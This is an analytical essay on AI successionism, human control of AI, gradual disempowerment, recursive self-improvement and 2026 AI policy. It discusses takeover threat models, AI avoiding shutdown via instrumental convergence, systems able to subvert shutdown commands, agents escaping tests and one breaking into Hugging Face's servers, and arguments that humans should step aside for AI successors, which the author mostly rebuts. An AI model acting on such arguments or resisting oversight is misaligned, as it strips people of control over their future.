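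In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton, who is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, described four great stages of the universe, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life produces designed beings. People can already make intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. Designers who do understand it could alter it deliberately, and their creations could design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition and that they can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. The abstract of Sutton's (2026) talk, *The future of AI*, recommends embracing the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", though in the podcast interview he accepted that some versions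 could be bad.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective about what should succeed humanity. In 2025 he invited about 100 people to a symposium in San Francisco on the "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. According to WIRED's account of the event, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience. A powerful machine that felt nothing would not qualify, nor would one that felt the same pleasure forever. Faggella thinks most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered. He also warned that the current race to build AI is reckless.

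Faggella has since put the question to scientists and philosophers on his podcast. The title of one episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sums up the position of the astronomer Martin Rees. Bratton, whose views on planetary computation fit the theme, was the guest on the thirtieth episode.

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, although he didn't quite say that. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the change in Musk's position as striking because he first became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Larry Page,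 a co-founder of Google.

### The argument that a successor could be better

The main argument for succession concerns moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. It has three premises:

1. Moral status does not depend on a being's species or on what it is made of.
2. AI could have whatever moral status does depend on, such as consciousness.
3. AI could have more of it than humans do.

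A future led by AI could therefore be better than one led by humans.

The first premise is quite plausible. If a hospital scan showed that an old friend had silicon chips instead of neurons, you probably wouldn't conclude that her pain no longer mattered.

Support for the third premise depends on what makes a life valuable. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers several possibilities. If pleasure and pain matter most, an AI could be capable of far more happiness than any human. If rationality matters most, an AI might surpass people as clearly as people surpass dogs. Some philosophers would deny that any being can have higher standing than humans, because they think every person has equal standing regardless of intelligence or happiness. They would need to explain why moral standing seems to increase from dogs to humans but can't increase further.

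Many opponents of succession would accept this conclusion, since it is only about what could be the case. To justify building a successor and stepping aside, supporters would also have to show that the AI people are likely to build would be of the valuable kind, and that the improvement would justify what people lose. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who opposes succession, complains that its supporters defend the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the likely one is good.

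The argument also doesn't explain why humans have to disappear. If AI lives are valuable, a world with both AIs and people seems better than a world with AIs alone. The philosopher Derek Shiller answered this objection in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argues that resources are limited, so if artificial creatures could have much better lives than people, humanity should arrange its own extinction to let them use the whole planet. This reasoning is consistent, but it is weaker if the successors can live away from Earth. Machines don't need air or farmland, and nearly all the Sun's energy misses the Earth.

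### Inevitable and good

Sutton argued separately in the interview that succession will happen whether or not anyone wants it. Sutton's premises are that no government or organisation can impose a single view of the future on humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that AI or "augmented humans" will take over. Including augmented humans makes the conclusion easier to defend, because it would also hold if they took over, as many transhumanists expect.

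Bans on human cloning show that people can prevent a particular technology without a common view of the future, although AI is much more tempting. The first step of Sutton's argument assumes that they need one. The last step, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is true of humans and gorillas, but the cleverest people seldom run countries, because institutions influence who gets power. Those institutions might fail if the gap in intelligence were wide enough. Sutton may well be right about the very long run, but "inevitable" is too strong for the next century.

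Even a correct prediction would not show that succession is good. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within a couple of billion years, and nobody thinks we should therefore make that happen sooner. Advice to embrace succession also makes sense only if people can still influence when or how it happens, in which case its timing or form is not inevitable. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, accepted all four steps but still objected. He said that a Russian in the 1900s who wanted change should have asked what kind of change before joining a revolution.

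### A future with nobody in it

The second premise depends on whether AI can be conscious, which nobody knows. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, so computation alone does not produce it. On this view, conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Seth could accept the first premise and agree that being made of silicon would not disqualify a conscious being from having moral status, while holding that a silicon computer might never be conscious.

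Functionalists, who think a mind consists in what a system does, reply with a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so you keep talking and behaving as before. If your experience faded, you would insist that the sunset looked as red as ever while hardly experiencing the color, which seems absurd. Seth's side can answer that no chip could do everything a living cell does.

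An AI's statements about whether it is conscious are not good evidence either way. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything. Kulveit adds that a chatbot persona that seems conscious can get attention and help from users, while companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious.

A successionist could respond that people often have to act under uncertainty. Suppose the resources that support 8 billion people could instead support a trillion digital minds, each worth a tenth as much as a person if conscious. Together, conscious digital minds would be worth as much as 100 billion people. Even with only a 10% chance that they are conscious, their expected worth would equal that of 10 billion people, more than the 8 billion they would replace. Anyone who simply maximises expected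 worth should therefore make the exchange and accept a 90% chance of a world in which nobody feels anything. I doubt many people would make that bet, and because nobody could undo it, there is good reason to wait for better evidence.

The case for a successor is much stronger if humanity is about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that people have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved, but suggest that an artificial successor could pass on some of that value if a catastrophe made extinction likely. In that case, people would lose nothing by creating one. The successor would have to be designed to preserve what people cared about, since an AI that killed everyone in pursuit of some accidental goal would have no particular reason to do so.

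### People who have not agreed

Kulveit's simplest objection is that most people want their children to inherit the future. Successionists would have to overrule or trick them, and neither would be legitimate. Teslo raises the same problem about handover. She says people in San Francisco discuss it without explaining what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary. He also points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and thinks it is a kind of entitlement to insist on running the future because humans were here first. He is right about nuclear weapons, but having little influence is no reason for people to give up the influence they have left. The charge of entitlement applies better to someone who wants humans to rule the galaxy forever than to someone who just wants to avoid being replaced.

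Commenters on the LessWrong post *Alignment and Succession* defend voluntary succession and say it is too early to rule out every form. It is hard to say what would make succession voluntary. If everyone had to agree, one refusal would stop it. A majority vote could force it on the minority. Letting each person choose is fairer, but those who refuse would remain and need land, energy and protection from much stronger successors.

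Humanity could also disappear without anyone forcing it or deciding on it. If AI companions became so appealing that couples had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations. Humanity as a whole would never have chosen to end, even though each person had chosen freely. The objection from consent is therefore weaker against a slow decline in which everyone alive lives out a full life than against a sudden takeover.

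### "Which side are you on?"

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended preferring humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003. Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are more or less important than other beings. In his view, things matter to someone, and human concerns matter to humans. This directly challenges Sutton's suggestion that people take the point of view of the universe.

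Williams then imagined that wise, fair-minded aliens arrive and conclude, after careful study, that this part of the universe would be better without people. Some humans might accept this reasoning and help the aliens. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans would be "Which side are you on?" On his view, people can defend humanity without first proving that it deserves to survive.

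Peter Singer, the best-known critic of favouring one's own species, replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence anyone who doubts the cause. If loyalty can excuse prejudice in favour of one's species, it is unclear why it can't excuse prejudice in favour of one's race. Williams's answer was that racists are usually embarrassed into inventing reasons for their preference, whereas "he's a human being" works as a reason by itself. This describes how most people think, but racists have not always felt that embarrassment.

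The best version of Williams's position allows a more limited partiality. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's, but may not take the stranger's kidney. Similarly, people may refuse to step aside for a superior AI, but that doesn't entitle them to mistreat it. Someone who accepts this kind of partiality can keep the first premise and still reject the demand that humans give way.

Loyalty to the human species also does not settle which future to prefer. Patel observed that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He was arguing that kinship with AI should not reassure people, but his example also counts against the view that human descendants are always better successors than AI.

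### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit examines why people might adopt successionism. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or are used to technology making life better. A belief that relieves this discomfort will spread whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it very efficiently because it lets people see the builders as heroes, the disaster as progress and the victims as proud parents.

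Kulveit thinks people assembled the case for AI replacing humans from older ideas. The campaign against speciesism let people call a preference for humans bigotry, and a long tradition of claiming to know where history is going made replacement sound like destiny. AI systems may now spread such ideas too, because personas that talk of partnership with humans or of their own consciousness attract followers.

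Several commenters objected that Kulveit was explaining away a view before answering it. One pointed out that a similar essay could be written about the fear of AI, which offers believers important secret knowledge. Another suspected that extreme pessimism was oddly comforting because it made failure nobody's fault. Kulveit replied that ethics is hard enough for people to find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism in the essay. At least one philosopher, Shiller, does favour replacement.

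If Kulveit's account is correct, successionism's popularity among AI developers is very weak evidence that the view is true, but the account does not show that any premise of the argument is false. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the room's temperature, though its reading may still be correct. The account is most useful to developers themselves, who have good reason to recheck their reasoning when it leads them to conclude that their job is a cosmic duty. Kulveit evidently sees that explaining the view's popularity does not refute it, because the essay has an appendix of direct counterarguments. The best of them is that people are far from the limits of their own wisdom, so they should become wiser before deciding on behalf of everyone who might ever live.

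### One small change per generation

Many opponents of succession are comfortable with slow change. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways chimpanzees could have lost their place. In the first, apes evolve into humans, roughly as our ancestors did. In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The first seems acceptable in a way the second does not, even if the llamas are excellent rulers.

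Suppose that parents begin to make small, well-intentioned changes to their children, so that each generation shares 99% of its traits with the one before. Each generation loves its children and sees them as human. But after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, only half of today's traits remain, and after about 11,500 years, roughly as long as people have farmed, only 1% remain.

None of the definitions gives a satisfying date for the change. Bostrom's would date it to the first generation with some capacity "greatly" beyond ours, but "greatly" is vague. Agar's fails because each generation could have children with the ones just before and after it, even if the first and last could not have children together. Under Roden's, the change might never happen, because although he allows disconnection to be gradual, nobody leaves the network if all of it changes together. His definition requires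 a split between two groups, so it would apply if half of humanity altered itself and moved away.

Perhaps there is no date, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. Anyone who thinks a nonhuman future must be a disaster would then have to say which loving parents should have stopped. But this helps successionists less than it seems to, because the lack of a sharp line in a gradual change does not make it acceptable to destroy humanity and put something else in its place.

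Slow change can go wrong too, because each generation judges the next alteration with a mind shaped by earlier ones. If employers prefer workers who need less sleep, and later workers who need less friendship, parents may agree to each step for their children's sake and end up with descendants the first parents would have pitied. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Altman's assurance that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate people" and not replace them. But a person who lets an assistant make a few more decisions each year is augmented at first, and after several decades may contribute nothing to those decisions.

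The chimpanzees in the llama story had no chance to refuse. A lineage seems to have changed, rather than been replaced, if its members at every stage could understand the next step and turn it down. This condition is hard to meet. Parents are legally free to decline an enhancement that every other child in the class has received, but their child will have to compete with those children for a job.

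## Human control: what can be controlled, and by whom

People who argue about keeping AI under human control often mean different things by "control". The word covers several abilities, and a person can have one without another. For example, parents may be free to refuse an enhancement for their child, but if the child then has to compete with enhanced classmates, the parents control their own decision but not the direction their society is taking.

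Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to decide claims. Operator control is the ability of whoever runs the system to correct or stop it. A technician who finds the agent rejecting valid claims can change its instructions, and the agent follows the new ones. Institutional control is an organisation's ability to decide whether and where it uses the system. The office can take the agent off disability claims, or go back to human staff. Societal control is the ability of people in general to steer the overall result, such as how well the country treats those who can't work. They do this by voting, striking, suing and choosing what to buy.

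Having one kind of control doesn't guarantee the others. Nobody controls a traffic jam, even though every driver in it controls a car. Conversely, a society could ban a machine that no operator would be able to stop. AI threatens societal control, which is fairly weak even without AI. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted a particular data centre switched off might not get its way, because courts protect the owner's rights.

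### What each framing means by control

| Framing | Control that concerns it most | What its supporters often take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Operator: will a very capable system accept correction? | If nobody can correct the system, it hardly matters who owns it |
| Normal technology | Institutional: where do organisations use AI, and who supervises it? | AI remains a tool that its operators can correct |
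| Social power | Institutional and societal: who decides, and who can refuse? | AI mostly does what its owners want |
| Economic abundance | Societal, mainly over how to share the gains | Operators stay in control while output grows |
| Autonomous computation | Operator for Wolfram, who doubts that people can predict AI; societal for Ellul, who doubts that they can resist it | Partial control is the most that people can hope for |
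| Posthuman transition | Societal: may humanity give up control, and who must agree? | There will be a time at which people can still choose |

These differences explain some unproductive arguments. Yudkowsky asks whether a superintelligence would let anyone switch it off. An answer about how slowly hospitals buy software would not reassure him, even if it were true, because it concerns institutional control. Similarly, a company that promises to keep humans in control may mean that its own engineers can stop its models. That does not answer a critic such as O'Sullivan, who asks why those engineers should decide.

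If a ruler replaced the army with obedient AI, the ruler would have complete operator control. That should satisfy anyone who fears only that AI will disobey, but control would have failed completely for the people the ruler used the AI against.

### When every off switch works

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe how people could lose societal control even while operators keep control of their AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they could not function without human participation. Once AI can replace that participation more cheaply, these institutions could gradually stop serving human interests without any AI rebelling. This resembles Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse", but Kulveit and his co-authors give culture a larger role and think even the people nominally in charge could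 lose power.

In the economic step, firms replace workers and then the managers whose approval slows the firms down. People lose their wages and much of their say in what the economy produces.

In culture, AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch, and provides many of the companions they talk to. Cultures have always needed enough living, working people to sustain them. A culture that machines produce and spread does not have this limit, so ideas that are bad for people could last much longer.

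The loss of political influence follows from both. As in the intelligence curse, the government comes to need little from its citizens. AI may also draft and interpret laws that have become too complicated for legislators to follow. Each loss makes the others worse, because poorer citizens have less influence over the state, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes. Any company could still switch off its AI at any time, but it would then lose its customers to a competitor that kept using AI.

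Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), objects that people could still have income after wages end. If AI systems own nothing, everything they earn goes to the people who own them. If they do own property, governments can tax it at more than 50%. People with money would also be the customers for culture, and would tend to avoid products that visibly ruined their users. Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states would lose power. If alignment works, truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders of the danger, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment works and all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

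Defenders of the paper reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't do that after full automation. Formal authority can also become ceremonial. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Wealth also doesn't fully protect people from cultural change, because culture influences what rich people want.

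The royal example partly supports Davidson, since English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. People at the top usually resist, and Davidson is probably right that drift alone would not remove them from power. But this does little to protect everyone else, because humans would still be in control if fifty people kept their power and eight billion lost theirs, even though societal control would be gone.

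Voters might stop the process earlier. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who expect their bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to make them powerless could similarly strike, boycott products or vote for bans while they still have some power. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity" and thinks that it, as well as the technology, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

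This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. It doesn't show that the opposition would win, and Jedlička claims only to widen the range of plausible futures. A successful movement in one country might also just shift AI development to another.

Davidson raises the further difficulty that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control. A taxi passenger doesn't drive but still decides where to go. That seems right as long as the passenger can tell where the taxi is heading and can get out.

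### The human bottleneck

Narayanan thinks people can keep this ability if AI development continues to need them at enough points. His September 2026 Substack note responds to speculation about an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's work AI was doing. He distinguishes several things that readers of the chart had confused with one another: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. None of these guarantees the next. Many software teams, for example, now have AI write nearly all their code but find they still need engineers.

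Narayanan predicts that AI will eventually do anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. In research, this might include noticing that a result is strange enough to abandon the plan. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good. People don't need to check every task, as long as the whole process has enough points for oversight and developers invest in helping people understand it.

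Full recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan calls "full RSI", could upset the balance. AI would choose the research questions, run the experiments, judge the results and train its successor without ever having to wait for a person. Narayanan considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a developer uses. One advantage is that an inspector would not have to define superintelligence before asking who chose an experiment and whether that person can explain it.

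The leading developers say they share the concern. Narayanan quotes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, because people could lose practical control of research they no longer understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar warning. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks the most likely is that AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people control the research.

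Competition pushes laboratories to remove the bottleneck of human review. The faster AI gets, the more speed they gain by removing it, even if the reviewers are as useful as ever. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, with eight days of work by AI and two days of review by people. Skipping the review makes the laboratory 25% faster. If AI then becomes eight times as fast, its part takes one day and the review still takes two, so skipping the review makes the laboratory three times as fast.

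Laboratories are already spending heavily on AI that does research. An OpenAI chart, reproduced in September by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares. In November Willison quoted a description of Anthropic's "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company train the same model with less computing. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing needed by three quarters. According to that description, the multipliers are a competitive advantage, and Claude is expected to discover them "entirely by itself". Such discovery by AI is one part of the loop that worries Narayanan.

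*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people too readily dismiss delays in deployment by vaguely citing competitive pressure. This is fair for the economy as a whole, where physical work, customers and laws will slow automation however eager managers are. The argument is weaker for research inside an AI company, which can remove a reviewer without any customer's permission. Human review will probably remain a bottleneck in hospitals and courts, but it is a much weaker one in AI laboratories, where Narayanan most wants to preserve it. Keeping it there would probably require a rule that also binds competitors.

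### Fewer hands or more

Someone has to enforce such a rule, which creates the central policy conflict. Restricting advanced AI could prevent a takeover but leave the technology with fewer people. Spreading it would make it harder for any one group to dominate the others, but also harder for anyone to stop AI development if it became too dangerous.

Suppose each group with the most powerful AI has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. With three groups, the chance that at least one loses control is about 3% a year. With a hundred, it is about 63%. If a single failure would kill everyone, three groups are much safer than a hundred.

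Now suppose that all the systems are reliable, and the danger is that their owners will use them to rule everyone else. If each group has one leader, the groups are equally strong, and more than half of them must conspire, then two leaders are enough when there are three groups. Among a hundred groups, 51 leaders would have to agree and keep the secret, so having a hundred groups is now much safer. People who fear AI takeover and people who fear tyranny can therefore both reason soundly and reach opposite conclusions about whether fewer groups are safer.

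How much harm one failure does depends on whether the other groups could contain it. If 99 well-defended groups can contain a failure by the hundredth, the 63% is a risk of damaging accidents rather than extinction. Advocates of resilience assume that they can. This assumption is reasonable for software attacks, but much less reasonable for a system that could defeat all 99.

Restrictions also differ in how much they concentrate power. A government can ban a capability for everyone, including itself, or it can decide who may have it. Both approaches give power to the enforcer, but only the second creates a privileged group of users. In 2026 the Trump administration took a version of the second approach, while two members of Congress proposed something closer to a ban for everyone.

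### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would review advanced models before their release. Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that the order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing, which would have required authority from Congress.

On 12 June the US government used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called chaotic. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The administration reportedly completed its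 framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

This is institutional control, in which one institution decides what others may sell and to whom. It did not make either model easier to correct. It may have had the real benefit of giving people more time to find dangerous flaws, but the public could not judge or contest rules it was not allowed to read. There was almost no societal control, except indirectly, in that Americans had elected the president.

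Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the action against Anthropic as arbitrary. It was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had neither run a formal test nor agreed on a threshold for danger, and because it was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it wanted to protect the public or punish the company. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that even a well-meant regulatory choke point becomes a political tool for later administrations, and that may have happened here without a change of administration.

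The institute would prefer developers to give the government's testing centre their models a few weeks before release, as several already do. This concentrates less power than a national licence would, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Stratfor says that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models. If so, a national licence would concentrate control of American AI but not of AI worldwide.

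### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader restriction in September. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's office says the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill has not become law.

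The bill's sponsors say it targets machines that humans cannot control, but the first of the two definitions of superintelligence in its summary is based on ability. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would therefore outlaw such a system even if it obeyed every instruction. This is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at virtually everything, and a court might find that some models of late 2026 already meet it. The second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also prohibit systems able to subvert shutdown commands, a provision that directly concerns operator control.

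The proposed regulator, a cabinet-level agency according to MeriTalk, would have institutional control. The ban is an attempt at societal control, since elected representatives would be refusing a technology on everyone's behalf. The bill makes most sense as a response to doubts that operators could stop a system once it was built, which would be a reason for society to prevent them from building it.

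A ban on superintelligence that also applied to the government would prevent a small group from having legal access to it. The ban would concentrate power in a different way, because the regulator would decide which weaker systems could proceed, and developers that already had the best permitted models might keep their lead while the ban was in force. An administration that wanted to favour one company could abuse the approval process much as it could abuse export controls, though a published statute would at least give other companies a legal basis for challenging decisions in court.

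### "Human control" according to Burnham, Xi and Trump

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the "Manchester Compact" he wants during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, with four guardrails. The first is a form of operator control, in which AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Two others would give outside institutions some control over developers, by having developers disclose risks and independent experts check their work. The last is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which would have society steer AI through its governments.

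Nobody can yet guarantee what the first guardrail requires. Faisal reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before, saying that no known method ensures a model will consistently do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Governments that took the guardrail literally would have to forbid some systems until someone solved the problem, but if they treat it as an aspiration, developers can sign up to it and carry on.

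China's president, Xi Jinping, has used similar words. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of his September talks with Trump, in which Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. "Misuse" suggests a concern with what people do with AI, as well as with whether it obeys. Burnham and Xi can both endorse human control while disagreeing about which humans should have it. In a one-party state, the government could have complete control of its AI while most citizens had no say in its use.

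Trump has been less willing to accept limits. He and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. By then, Trump's administration had restricted two American companies' models, so he seems to object more to rules that would bind his government than to government control itself.

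The one specific commitment concerns war. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target and can call off the attack at any time, or that the officer has ten seconds to approve a target AI has chosen and no way to check why AI chose it.

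## Agency: whether AI, people or institutions do the acting

If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that AI has chosen, it is hard to say who carried out the attack. The answer depends partly on what counts as an agent. Companies use "agent" for a kind of product, but people who argue about whether AI really acts usually mean one of three other things.

A thing has goal-directed agency if the best way to predict its behaviour is to ascribe goals to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and illustrated it in the 1970s with a chess computer. You could in principle predict the computer's next move from the currents in its circuits, or by working through its program line by line, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer is trying to win and look for its best move. You can also predict a thermostat's behaviour by assuming it wants the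 room to be at 20 degrees, but this adds nothing because the mechanism is so simple.

Responsible agency is the capacity to answer for one's acts, which involves understanding the reasons for and against them, explaining them, accepting blame and making amends. A dog that steals food has a goal but lacks this capacity, so its owner is held responsible.

Historical agency is the power to change how events turn out on a large scale. Markets and states both have this power, although a market cannot be held legally responsible if it ruins a region.

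| | Do goals predict what it does? | Can it answer for its acts? | Does it shape history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess computer | Yes | No | Hardly |
| An ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Seldom alone |
| A market | Not very well | No | Yes |
| A state | Often | Partly, through courts and elections | Yes |

### What each framing needs

The argument that AI could take over requires only that AI have goal-directed agency. If assuming a goal is the most accurate way to predict a system, instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect the system to seek resources and avoid shutdown, whether or not it is conscious or deserves blame. A chess computer, for example, captures a queen without ill will. The argument concludes that AI could have enormous historical agency, but does not assume this as a premise.

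Goals ascribed to an AI system have to predict its behaviour over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Someone who ascribes goals only after the system has acted can explain anything it did by saying that it wanted to do it. The assumption that a coding agent wants to finish its task predicts its behaviour over the next hour quite well, but is little help in predicting what it would do with a year and no task.

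Blame requires responsible agency, which no present AI clearly has. A model can write an apology, but it owns nothing it could use to compensate anyone. Retraining it after a mistake is more like repairing a brake than punishing a driver. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* objects to the idea that people and machines act together as two agents, because it equates what an algorithm does with agency. This is a good reason not to let a program share the blame, but not a reason to deny that it can have goal-directed agency. A chess computer is a tool, yet the best way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win.

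People who see AI as a normal technology or as social power mainly deny that it has historical agency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations and laws will largely determine what AI does to society, while critics of the industry think its owners will. Both groups can accept that a model pursues a goal during a task. Farrell and colleagues reject the view that large models are intelligent agents, but they compare the models with markets, and so attribute a kind of historical agency to them.

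### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, warn that the word "autonomous" causes a similar confusion. An autonomous machine works out what to do as it runs, from the conditions it meets, without asking anyone. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company available. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, while a more autonomous version picks the older company or tosses a coin. In people, autonomy means the freedom to choose, which makes them morally responsible. People who hear that a machine is autonomous may think it has this freedom and fear that it will serve its own interests.

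Johnson and Verdicchio also describe "sociotechnical blindness", which is overlooking the people behind a machine. Programmers give it goals, managers decide to release it, and other people monitor and maintain it. Anyone who forgets these people will credit the machine with their choices. In a well-known thought experiment, a chess robot kills a person who tries to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that such a robot would need a way to detect people, a weapon and instructions for using it, and that its goal would trace back to a human designer.

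The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He imagined a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Matthias thought that nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody is fairly to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio answer, similarly, that designers who gave the robot a reason to gallop should also have made it avoid obstacles.

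People can make every part of a system and still get results that none of them intended. In 1696 England began taxing houses by their number of windows, so owners bricked up windows. Legislators wrote the whole law, but none of them wanted darker houses. Developers have even less control over a language model, because nobody writes the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that machines can learn, but argue that programming and hardware limit what they can do. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, will never climb a wall. They also cite a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but not new kinds of action, such as getting into online banking. An agent with a command line has much wider limits, because it can do almost anything a person can do by typing, including breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

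This is a serious problem for Johnson and Verdicchio's claims about predictability, but not for their view that releasing a machine is a human act. People are often responsible for harm they did not intend if they should have foreseen it. A developer whose agents escape from a test in 2027 will find it hard to argue that the accident was unforeseeable.

### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, as one of its Millennium Prizes, for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. News coverage credited different actors. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits AI,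 the line below it credits mathematicians at OpenAI, and the opening sentence credits 10,000 autonomous agents "under their direction". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits a start-up.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and on 1 September they began assigning groups of AI agents to all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by solving a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this result, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of roughly 10,000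 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the effort began.

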